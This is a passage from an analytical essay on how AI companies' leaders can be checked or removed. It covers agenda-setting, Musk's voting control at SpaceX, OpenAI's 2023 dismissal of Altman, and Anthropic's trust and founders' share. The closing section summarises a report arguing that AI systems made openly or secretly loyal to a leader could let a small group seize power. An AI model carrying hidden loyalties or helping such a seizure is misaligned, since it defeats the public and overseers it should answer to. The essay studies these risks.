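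Each option therefore loses to one of the others, so a chair who chooses the order of the votes can get any result. To get an immediate release, the chair first puts limited release against delay. Limited release wins, then loses to immediate release in the second vote. To get a delay, the chair starts with the two kinds of release. The members could defeat this by voting tactically, but only if they knew each other's preferences and saw what the chair was doing.

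A chair who controls the budget can also use it to gain influence over other members, though this works more slowly. The chair can find computing power for one member's favourite research project and keep another member's waiting. Neither decision looks like a bribe, but the members will notice whose projects get resources.

The council also depends on staff to carry out its orders. If the staff owe their promotions to the chair, they may respond to a vote to halt a training run by discussing for weeks whether a halt is feasible. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Staff can also restrain a leader by refusing to obey, at least until AI systems can do the staff's work.

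Finally, the chair can change the rules on removal. If dismissing the chair takes four votes out of seven, and the chair can vote, the chair needs three allies to be safe. If it takes five votes, the chair needs two allies, and if it takes six, only one. A chair could sincerely propose raising the threshold as protection against hasty decisions.

All of these powers have ordinary uses, since somebody has to nominate people and write agendas. The other members therefore struggle to tell when the chair is abusing those powers, which is the imperfect information in Svolik's model.

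### Elon Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX disclosed Musk's control of the company to investors before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. It had become an AI developer that February, when it absorbed xAI, another of Musk's companies and the maker of the Grok models.

The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each, while Class B shares have ten. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the sale would leave Musk with 82.3% of the votes if the banks managing it used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX (2026) announced when the sale closed that they had. Musk holds 42.5% of the company's equity, according to Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control*.

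Class B holders also vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. CNA reports that the board has nine members, so Class B holders elect five. Only Class B holders can vote to remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he has more than 90% of their votes, so no one can remove him from either job without his consent.

Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance expert at Harvard Law School, told Reuters reporters Wang and Binnie that this provision "is not common". Boards usually decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who disagrees can replace the board. Meta is closer to this usual arrangement. When the company, then called Facebook, went public in 2012, several early shareholders had extra votes. Voting power became more concentrated as early investors sold their shares, and Mark Zuckerberg now has a majority of the votes. The usual arrangement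 gives directors little protection against a controlling founder, but they can at least dismiss him and make him overrule them in public.

The same concentration could happen at SpaceX, because Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holders sell them. Musk also votes about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he hasn't yet earned. To earn most of them, he must raise SpaceX's market value and establish a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market value and on data centres away from Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. If he leaves the company first, he doesn't earn them.

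By the prospectus's figures, everyone else holds about 477 million Class B shares. Musk could therefore sell every Class B share he has already earned and still win any Class B vote with his unearned ones, as long as the company issued no more to other people. He could use these unearned shares, which depend on his continued employment, to prevent anyone from dismissing him.

Shareholders who object have few options. They could normally bring a derivative suit, a claim against directors on the company's behalf, but at SpaceX they must hold 3% of the shares to do so, a stake worth about $53 billion at the listing price. At Tesla, a shareholder with nine shares brought the suit that led a Delaware court to void Musk's $56 billion pay package, though the state's Supreme Court later reinstated it. A SpaceX shareholder who met the 3% threshold would also have to show that a director had breached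 a duty through fraud, deliberate misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A reckless decision to release an AI model, made in good faith, would probably not qualify.

Reuters reported in April that the company would force disputes into arbitration. The June terms instead require shareholders to go first to a specialised Texas business court, with arbitration only if another court finally refuses to send the case there. Shareholders give up class actions and jury trials in either forum. Most shareholder proposals also need support from holders of 3% of the voting shares, and the proposers must canvass holders of at least 67% of the votes, which they can't do without including Musk.

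Musk dominates SpaceX if the test is whether the others could stop or remove him. The directors have legal duties and could vote against him, but he has the votes to replace them. This doesn't show how he would respond to a safety objection. SpaceX also depends heavily on him. It warned investors that his death or departure could significantly disrupt its management, and it has no life insurance on him.

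Mark Uyeda of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, says unhappy investors need not buy the shares. That is a reasonable answer to investors, though funds that track a stock index may have little choice. It doesn't help people who have never owned shares in an AI company but might be harmed by a powerful system it built.

### The case for founder control

There is a serious argument for letting founders keep control, especially in AI. Investors who can sell their shares tomorrow may care more about this quarter's profit than about a danger several years away. If a safety test goes badly a week before a launch, a founder they can't dismiss can delay the launch and let the share price fall. A founder can also spend money on research that will take decades to pay off. Both are harder for a chief executive who might lose the job over one bad year.

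SpaceX is some evidence for the claim that founders take a long view. According to CNA, the company lost $4.94 billion in 2025, and its capital spending on AI rose from $5.6 billion to $12.7 billion in a year, partly funded by profits from its Starlink satellite business. Impatient shareholders might well have objected. But this patience is in pursuit of faster AI development, and a founder who plans thirty years ahead can still take enormous risks every year.

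The argument also holds only if the founder is more cautious than the investors, and extra votes don't ensure that. They protect a founder from investors who want to slow down as well as from those who want to hurry. The shares Musk has yet to earn reward him for growth and, in part, for building vast computing capacity. Investors sometimes have good reasons to want caution. For example, a pension fund that owns a slice of the whole economy could lose more from a serious AI accident than it gains from one developer's early launch.

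SpaceX makes a different argument, that Musk's large stake gives him an economic incentive to help the company succeed. That is true while he has the stake, but the company also warned that he may sell once a 366-day restriction ends. He could then keep control of the board with much less money at risk. Even if he doesn't sell, the stake makes him care about the company's losses, while much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people.

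The case for making a founder irremovable is strongest when the founder has already given up large profits for safety and is still in charge. Even then, a mission guardian might resist impatient investors without making one person irremovable. Anthropic's founders at least need a majority among themselves to use their special votes.

### Safeguards that work early

A safeguard against gradual domination must take effect while the other members can still enforce it. The simplest example is regular meetings at which members have a right to information. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions such as ruling councils and parties can make dictatorships more stable, because regular meetings under rules that everyone respects let the ruler's allies see what the ruler is doing. The allies are then less likely to mistake an innocent decision for a power grab, which also benefits the ruler.

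The council could meet on fixed dates, let any two members call an extra meeting, and give every member direct access to the original test results. Under these rules, cancelling a meeting or locking a file would be much stronger evidence against the chair than appointing an ally. In the earlier example, either act might raise the members' suspicion from 20% to 70% while they still had an 80% chance of removing the chair.

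Meetings can't do this if they have become a formality. Boix and Svolik expect rulers to abandon power-sharing institutions once the balance of power has shifted far enough. Timoneda (2020) argues that dictators in a crisis also create institutions to show the rank and file how strong they are, and bring in new allies to dilute the influence of possible plotters. A chair who suddenly wants to enlarge the council and hold more meetings may therefore be trying to share power or to protect their own. It matters who chooses the new members and whether those members can see anything the chair would prefer to hide.

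Letting other people make the appointments solves part of this problem. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Beatriz Magaloni argues that a dictator's promise to share power is credible when the ruling party controls access to political posts and its members expect it to outlast him. An ambitious official can then build a career without being the ruler's favourite. The council could do something similar by letting an outside body fill its vacancies and by requiring several council members to approve the hiring or dismissal of the head of safety testing. But if the chair can dismiss the outside body's members, the chair can still control who fills the vacancies.

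Special voting rights can be set to expire, for example after seven years unless the other shareholders renew them, or when the founder leaves or sells most of their shares. SpaceX's Class B holders keep their power to elect most of the board for as long as a single Class B share exists. Investors can get an expiry date most easily before a founder sells shares to the public, when they can still refuse to invest. After the sale, a founder with most of the votes has little reason to agree to one.

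An expiry date also sets in advance when the founder must give up control. Nobody has to prove bad faith or organise a rebellion, and an honest founder can ask for renewal. But a good founder may lose control at a bad time, or rush a project to finish it before the deadline.

### Do leaders obey term limits?

Term limits apply the same idea to the office itself, and presidents have often tested them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed every attempt to evade term limits since 2000, covering 234 incumbents in 106 countries (University of Virginia School of Law). About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their permitted time made a serious attempt to stay, and two-thirds of those attempts succeeded (*How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*, Democracy Digest).

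Together these figures mean that roughly two in nine presidents overstayed. Term limits are therefore useful, though they fail most often against presidents who are determined to stay. Some of the presidents who left on time would presumably have done so anyway.

None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution. Many amended it, as Paul Kagame did in Rwanda. Evo Morales of Bolivia relied on sympathetic judges to reinterpret the term limit. Vladimir Putin handed the Russian presidency to a successor he could control and later took it back. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts mostly failed to stop these attempts and often approved them, and they suggest that broad resistance movements might work better. In one exception, Colombia's constitutional court prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, after an amendment had allowed him a second.

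The kind of term limit may matter too. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a rule that makes them leave for a while than one that bans them for life, because they can hope to return. Their absence also gives other political forces time to grow stronger. The council might therefore require its chair to step down for three years after serving six. A new chair would see the files and appoint some of the staff, and the members would find out whether the organisation could run without its old leader. Putin's return shows that this approach works badly if the departing leader chooses the replacement.

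A company's founder may be able to escape a term limit more easily than a president can, because a founder with most of the votes can often change the company's rules. Changing the founder's term limit should therefore also require the consent of someone whom the founder can neither appoint nor outvote. Judging by what presidents have done, that person should expect the founder to ask for an amendment, probably with a good reason.

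## Boards, foundations and trusts with the power to remove a leader

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to create a guardian of their mission that the chief executive can neither appoint nor outvote. OpenAI's is a foundation and Anthropic's is a trust. Both have the legal right to change the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Making a dismissal last is harder than granting that right, because staff can resign, suppliers can withhold computing power, and the dismissed leader can lobby both to do so.

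A right to remove a leader works if the leader expects its holders to use it when they have good reason, and expects the removal to last. Such a leader will be careful, so the holders may never need to use it. A leader who doubts either can ignore the right, however clear the charter is. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned to the post within a week.

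### Five days at OpenAI

At that time a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, which was the only part investors could buy equity in. The non-profit's directors chose their own successors and had no duty to increase investors' profits. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Sam Altman had helped design this structure to protect the company from commercial pressure. The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so the other four could outvote them.

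Those four dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day.

Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, joined venture capitalists and employees in pressing the board to take Altman back. The directors instead hired a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They included Murati and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a working paper by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026),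 the attempted dismissal nearly wiped out OpenAI and its investors.

The board gave in on the Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left. He rejoined the board the following March.

The employees' threat was powerful partly because each person's best choice depended on what everyone else would do. Suppose a company of 770 people can survive losing 200 of them but not 500. An employee who expects only a few others to leave should stay, because the job and the shares will keep their value, but one who expects 500 to leave should go too, because the shares will soon be worthless. Whichever outcome most employees expect can come about because they expect it. Employees could see how many colleagues had signed the letter, and Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of leaving. The directors had given staff no reason to think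 that the company would be better off without Altman.

Nobody knows how many of the 700 would have left. Some may have signed because their colleagues were watching. But the directors could not safely test the threat, because if it was real, they would have lost the company.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

The accounts of the directors' motives differ, and the difference affects what other companies should learn from the episode.

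The law firm WilmerHale completed a review for OpenAI's new board in March 2024. It found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also criticised them for acting without a full inquiry and without warning the people the company depended on. OpenAI published only a summary, and the board that commissioned the review owed its existence to Altman's return, so outsiders can't easily check the findings.

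Helen Toner, one of the four directors, emphasized different points in a podcast interview two months later. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, Sutskever testified that he had written the other three directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Murati had supplied much of the material. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. His account is mainly about Altman's honesty and management, but it also fits Svolik's model, in which people who could remove a leader hold back until they think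 they can succeed.

Press and academic accounts often include safety among the causes. Fried and Reiter, for example, say that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons".

The review could be right that no product caused the dismissal, and Toner could also be right that safety was one reason Altman's candour mattered so much. A board responsible for safety relies on the chief executive for most of what it knows about the company's models. If it stops believing him, it has a safety problem even when no particular model has alarmed anyone. If both accounts are right, though, the directors had no specific danger to show the staff. Losing trust in a chief executive is a respectable reason to dismiss him, but it is unlikely to persuade 770 people who like him and own shares.

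### Who can remove Altman now

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation has power over the commercial company's directors, owns 26% of the company and can veto its major transactions, so its legal position is strong. That position also can't easily be bargained away, because OpenAI began as a non-profit and the authorities in California and Delaware still regulate it.

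The foundation is much less independent in practice. According to Fried and Reiter, it has appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board. Altman sat on both boards when the new structure began. If the company's board approved a risky release and the foundation then reviewed it, nearly the same people would be reviewing their own decision, after spending months on the product and its expected revenue. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out charitable grants.

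One advantage of the overlap is that the foundation's directors know what the company is doing. OpenAI has tried to keep some of this benefit without the conflict of interest. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, to its board. Like Zico Kolter, the head of the Safety and Security Committee, he is not a director of the company but attends its board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano can hear the company's plans without sharing responsibility for its profits, but he and Kolter can't win a foundation vote by themselves.

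The committee's power to halt a release, under the memorandum with California's attorney general, may prove more useful than the power to dismiss Altman. A halt delays one product. Employees keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares, and nobody has to find a new chief executive at short notice. The committee can therefore threaten a halt more credibly than a dismissal. It can also use this power several times, whereas the directors of 2023 could realistically use their much more drastic power of dismissal only once.

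Even so, the chief executive or his designee makes the initial release decision and chooses the internal advisers who study the test results. If those advisers overlook or understate a danger, the committee may never realise there is something to halt. According to Fried and Reiter, the duties of the company's directors require them to ignore investors entirely on safety and security matters, so they can't excuse a bad decision by citing their duties to shareholders. This requirement helps only if the directors know about the danger.

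None of these changes would stop another walkout. If the board dismissed Altman and 90% of the staff threatened to leave, the foundation could appoint new directors, but they would face the same threat. Fried and Reiter conclude that the restructuring leaves this risk in place.

### Anthropic's two special shares

During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. Time reports that he told them it could not. When TheWrap asked Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, whether she could see it happening at Anthropic, she said, "Yes, I think we could" (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

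Anthropic has since added another layer to its governance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share sale, describes five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one is for sale.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
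| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, with a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Normally none |

Classes F, T and E have no claim on profits. Any four of the seven founders can direct the founders' share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes, so four people can decide every general shareholder vote and elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

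The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, except through the board. TheWrap quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying in 2023 that the trust would be unable to terminate employees even once it had its full powers, and the prospectus gives it no such right. If the trustees wanted Amodei to go, they would first ask their four directors to dismiss him. If one refused, the vote would fail three to four, and the trustees would have to replace that director and try again. The delay protects the company from a hasty decision but also gives a chief executive time to organise.

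The trust's majority on Anthropic's board may be weaker than it looks. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, but Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the appointments in an online forum, could match only some of them to announced trust appointments. He thought it likely that Anthropic was also counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, as a trust appointee. The blogger thezvi also says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that one of the trust's seats is less straightforward than the rest. If an executive holds that seat, the trust may have only three outside directors when it needs four votes.

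Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Reuters reported in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She can't stop the trust from electing its directors, but she has a say in other board business that an independent committee would normally handle.

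### How strong is the trust?

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. When one leaves, the others choose a replacement in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had become a trustee. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders had helped select the first trustees. The founders' involvement could help preserve Anthropic's mission, but it could also make the trustees less independent. Frazier called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

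The trust should have five members, but it apparently had only three or four as the listing approached. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, citing Bloomberg, listed four in July 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Anthropic said it would appoint a fifth. Kingston later listed only three, without Cuéllar.

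The number of trustees matters because a small trust concentrates power. If three trustees decide by majority, two people whom no shareholder elected can replace most of the board of a company that expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. With four trustees, a two-two split could prevent the trust from acting. An empty fifth seat makes both problems worse, and the trustees could fill it.

Kingston also worries about the trustees' expertise. He thinks they cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but know less about how people might lose control of AI systems. thezvi likewise calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Bernanke can notice that an executive is hiding something without being a computer scientist. But trustees who can't judge a technical warning will have to decide whom to believe, and in a crisis the people with the most confident explanations will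 often work for the chief executive.

Stockholders can also vote to abolish the trust, but the exact threshold is hard to establish. Before the filing, it was reported to be 85% of stockholders' votes. That figure may not apply to the company that went public, because Anthropic created the founders' share and the employees' Class E stock as part of the listing. thezvi reads the new terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

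If that is right, the charter gives a formal power to much the same coalition of staff and a popular chief executive that defeated OpenAI's board. At Anthropic, they could hold a vote instead of having to organise a revolt over a weekend. Class E weakens the employees' financial motive, because its votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. But an employee can still side with the founders out of loyalty, or because they have better information than the trustees.

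### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of guardians who do too much

People usually worry that a mission guardian will be too weak. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians can also do too much, and that companies have paid too little attention to this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Investors put in money to make a profit. A guardian can override them and sacrifice profit for the company's mission.
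2. "Benefiting humanity" is open-ended in a way that profit is not, so a company can't write a contract that rewards guardians for achieving it.
3. The guardians choose themselves or their successors, and investors can't replace them. They are agents without principals.
4. With neither rewards nor supervision to guide them, guardians may give in too easily or act too drastically.
5. If they act too drastically, the people they have harmed may fight back, and the mission may end up worse off than before. Fried and Reiter call harm to both investors and mission "double trouble".
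6. Double trouble has occurred at both companies whose guardians investors could not dismiss, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.
7. A power for investors to dismiss the guardians, which they call a kill switch, would reduce this risk.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could override it to protect Ben & Jerry's "social mission" and "brand integrity". These directors would choose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

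In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's right to sell the ice cream. Ben & Jerry's and Unilever then faced boycotts, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever fought each other in court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors' attempt to end those sales had made them harder to end. Unilever separated itself from its ice-cream businesses in 2025.

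Fried and Reiter add that Unilever's chief executive resigned and that the company's market value fell by billions of dollars, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The boycott may not have caused all of this, since the share price of a company that size falls for many reasons. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.) It is much clearer why the directors' own plan failed. They controlled the mission, but Unilever used its control of the contracts and factories to get around their decision.

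Two cases are a small sample, even if no others exist. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that Ben & Jerry's guardians worked well enough for two decades. The press covers meltdowns, but nobody outside a company hears about it when a guardian quietly persuades the company to cancel a bad project. A list of famous fights will therefore make guardians look worse than they are.

OpenAI is also an uncertain example of premise 5. If the WilmerHale review is right, the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were putting safety ahead of profit. A board can lose trust in its chief executive at any company. Fried and Reiter can reply that a board answerable to investors would have been more careful about a decision that could destroy their investment, and that seems likely. The claim that OpenAI became less safe is harder to support. Sutskever and Murati left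 and founded competing companies, but nobody can observe how OpenAI's safety work would have gone if the board had not acted.

The risk depends on a sharp conflict between the guardians' mission and investors' interests. Foundations or trusts control Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and Hershey, the chocolate maker, without this trouble, because their missions largely match what investors want. Mission entities also control Patagonia and Bosch, but those companies have no outside investors whose interests could conflict with the mission. An AI company with a guardian has a demanding public mission and needs an enormous amount of outside money, so it can't easily copy either arrangement.

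### A switch that works at the wrong time

A kill switch that lets investors remove guardians who go too far should make guardians more careful, but it could also take away their power when the public most needs protection.

Suppose abolishing the guardians would cost shareholders $10 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and reputational damage. Shareholders who care only about money would tolerate the guardians delaying a release at a cost of $2 billion. But if the guardians blocked a model worth $50 billion, these shareholders would gain $40 billion by abolishing them. The most capable models are likely to be among both the most profitable and the most dangerous, so these shareholders would accept many of the guardians' smaller decisions but override the few that could prevent a catastrophe.

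A high threshold reduces this problem. If abolition requires 85% of the votes, shareholders with a little more than 15% can protect the guardians, and investors with stakes across the whole economy may have reason to do so. But the threshold also protects guardians who are making a terrible mistake.

Fried and Reiter accept much of this objection. They say a kill switch would make guardians more likely to do too little and would substantially weaken their ability to protect society. They don't claim to know whether OpenAI would serve the public better with a kill switch. Their case is mainly about what investors should want and what future companies will choose. They also think guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because competitors without guardians will take the opportunities the cautious companies give up.

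OpenAI's experience partly weakens the objection. Its guardians were not subject to a legal kill switch, yet employees and investors defeated them in five days. Guardians without a kill switch may therefore be much less secure than they look, and the practical choice may be between a formal way to overrule them and an informal one. A formal switch at least lets a company set the terms in advance. For example, the charter could delay the effect of a vote to abolish the guardians by six months, and keep any halt they had ordered in force until then. Investors could still remove guardians who had become reckless, but could not use that power to release a halted model immediately. Six months is a long time in AI, so investors would probably resist such a rule, and a company would find it easiest to adopt before it needed their money.

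### What the founders' share changes

Fried and Reiter finished their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the founders' share. They described a trust that investors could abolish, and predicted that the threat of abolition would keep the trustees from acting as OpenAI's directors had. With the founders' share, that threat comes from the founders instead of the investors.

After the share sale, each founder also has about 1.6% of the total votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express. Together with the special share, the seven control about 61%. If the old 85% threshold still applied and counted all of these votes, the founders would need about three-fifths of the remaining votes to abolish the trust. Outside investors could not abolish it even together, because they have only about 39%. The actual rule may count votes differently, but thezvi's reading also gives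 the decisive role to founders and employees.

This makes it more likely that the trustees will do too little. Under the arrangement Fried and Reiter described, trustees who moved against Amodei had to fear investors, though the investors might have been glad to see him go. Now they also have to fear his close-knit co-founders. Amodei doesn't dominate Anthropic as Musk dominates SpaceX, because he has only one of the founders' seven votes and the trust's directors can dismiss him. But the trustees would need to expect at least some of his closest colleagues to accept the dismissal.

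The founders' share also revives the opposite danger. The founders can outvote investors for the sake of the mission, their special votes don't depend on how much stock they own, and no investor can replace them. The prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which makes them self-appointed mission guardians in much the sense Fried and Reiter mean. Investors may once have been able to dismiss Anthropic's guardians, but they can't dismiss this second set. If the founders decided to stop selling a profitable model, outside shareholders could do little except sell their shares.

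Unlike the trustees, the founders have money at stake, because each still owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock. This gives them a reason to avoid wrecking the company, although they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. They may well be better guardians than the trustees, because they know far more, and than the investors, because they have probably thought more about AI risk. But Fried and Reiter's reasons for caution apply to them too.

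The trust should gain relative power over time, because the founders' share lapses once enough of them have left. The trust will then have the most influence in the company. Until that happens, it is weakest against the people who run Anthropic, during the years they expect to be the most dangerous.

### Making a dismissal last

The directors who dismissed Altman lacked information they could share, a successor whom staff would accept, employee support, and funding that nobody could quickly withdraw. A board probably needs all four. If each were independently 80% likely, a board would have all four only 41% of the time. In practice the four tend to occur together, because good evidence helps a board persuade both staff and a successor.

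Directors need evidence that doesn't come through the chief executive, and they must be able to share some of it. OpenAI's directors had a 52-page memo but told employees almost nothing, perhaps because their lawyers feared a lawsuit. A board could have an outside investigator examine serious complaints and write a summary for staff. The investigation would take weeks and the chief executive would probably hear about it, so the board would also need the power to suspend releases in the meantime. An observer such as Christiano can also help by telling the guardians early when the company's board isn't getting all the relevant information.

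A board must have a successor ready before it dismisses a chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it appointed two interim chief executives in a weekend, and the first joined the campaign to bring him back. A board that starts looking for a replacement only when it is angry with the chief executive reveals its intentions, so it should review possible successors every year. It should also ask them privately whether they would serve after a dismissal as well as after a retirement.

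Staff support is harder to arrange, because employees may oppose a dismissal for good reasons. They often know the leader better than the directors do, and a board that can ignore 90% of them could do a lot of damage. But employees should be able to judge the decision without fearing for their savings. When the crisis at OpenAI began, its staff held valuable equity that they would have lost if the company had collapsed. A company could promise to buy back a limited number of employees' shares at a recent price if it dismissed its chief executive. It could also ask its largest investors not to hire its staff in bulk for a few months afterwards. The buyback seems better, because the hiring restriction might hurt workers and could break competition law.

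Investors can put similar pressure on the board by withholding money. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who notes that venture capitalists often pay in stages and can use the next payment to push a company away from safety. Public shareholders have less of this power, because the company loses no cash when they sell their shares to another investor. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to figures thezvi quotes from the prospectus. A new chief executive could use that to pay the staff for a long time, even if nobody would lend to the company. But thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so its board could withstand losing investors' support for a month much more easily than for a few years.

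## What changes when AI replaces the people a leader depends on

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 but had to take him back, because the company could not run without the staff who sided with him. More often, dependence on subordinates restrains leaders. A chief executive whose engineers would resign over an order has a good reason not to give it, whatever the company's charter allows. So does a president whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems could do the work of those engineers and soldiers, leaders would lose that reason for restraint, even if the rules stayed the same.

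### The supporters a leader needs

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes political systems by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition is roughly enough voters to win an election, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

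The size of the coalition affects whether a leader wins support with private payments or public projects. A leader with $100 million to spend and ten essential supporters can give each of them $10 million, and no public project is likely to be worth as much to them. With a million essential supporters, the same money comes to $100 each, and a hospital will probably win more support than the cash. Supporters also have less bargaining power if the leader can easily replace them, as with a general whose job a thousand officers would gladly take.

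When a leader replaces a supporter with an AI system that can do the same job, the leader's coalition gets smaller. The system may also weaken the supporter before then, because a general who knows he is replaceable will hesitate to object.

The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, find the argument intuitively appealing but say that its tests suffer from omitted variable bias, so the effects attributed to coalition size may be due to something else. The worry about AI depends only on the weaker claim, which is hard to deny, that leaders can't do much without people to carry out their orders.

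Leaders also depend on other people for money. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* studies leaders who face a possible revolution. These leaders can restrict freedoms that help people organise or win people over with better public services, and the choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Oil and foreign aid help leaders survive because neither requires many citizens to work. A government that earned most of its income from AI labour might be in a similar position, with less to lose from a general strike.

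### Refusal as a check

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. Richardson had no legal power to veto the order, and he could obstruct it only because Nixon needed somebody else to carry it out.

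People who are needed for a plot can also expose it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of objecting publicly or warning someone, independently of the others. The chance that they all stay quiet falls quickly as the plot grows:

| People the plot needs | Chance that they all stay quiet |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |

Real people are much less independent than this. Many soldiers who hate an order will obey it if they expect their comrades to. Officials can obstruct an elected government that is doing what it promised. Refusal is therefore an unreliable check, and sometimes an undesirable one. But people are more likely to refuse a worse order, and a leader can't abolish their ability to refuse by changing the rules.

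### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and they say plainly that the systems of 2025 were far from this. Their argument is roughly as follows:

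1. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
2. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties.
3. A few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.
4. Each of these makes the others more likely.
5. A small group, or even one person, could therefore seize power, including in an established democracy.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. People will press for systems that obey the law, especially in government and the armed forces. But a leader might still get loyal systems through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable. In one invented scenario, a company trains AI replacements for its senior engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. In another, a country in a military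 crisis buys combat robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. Asking for the robots' obedience doesn't look like a power grab, because the head of state is the lawful commander.

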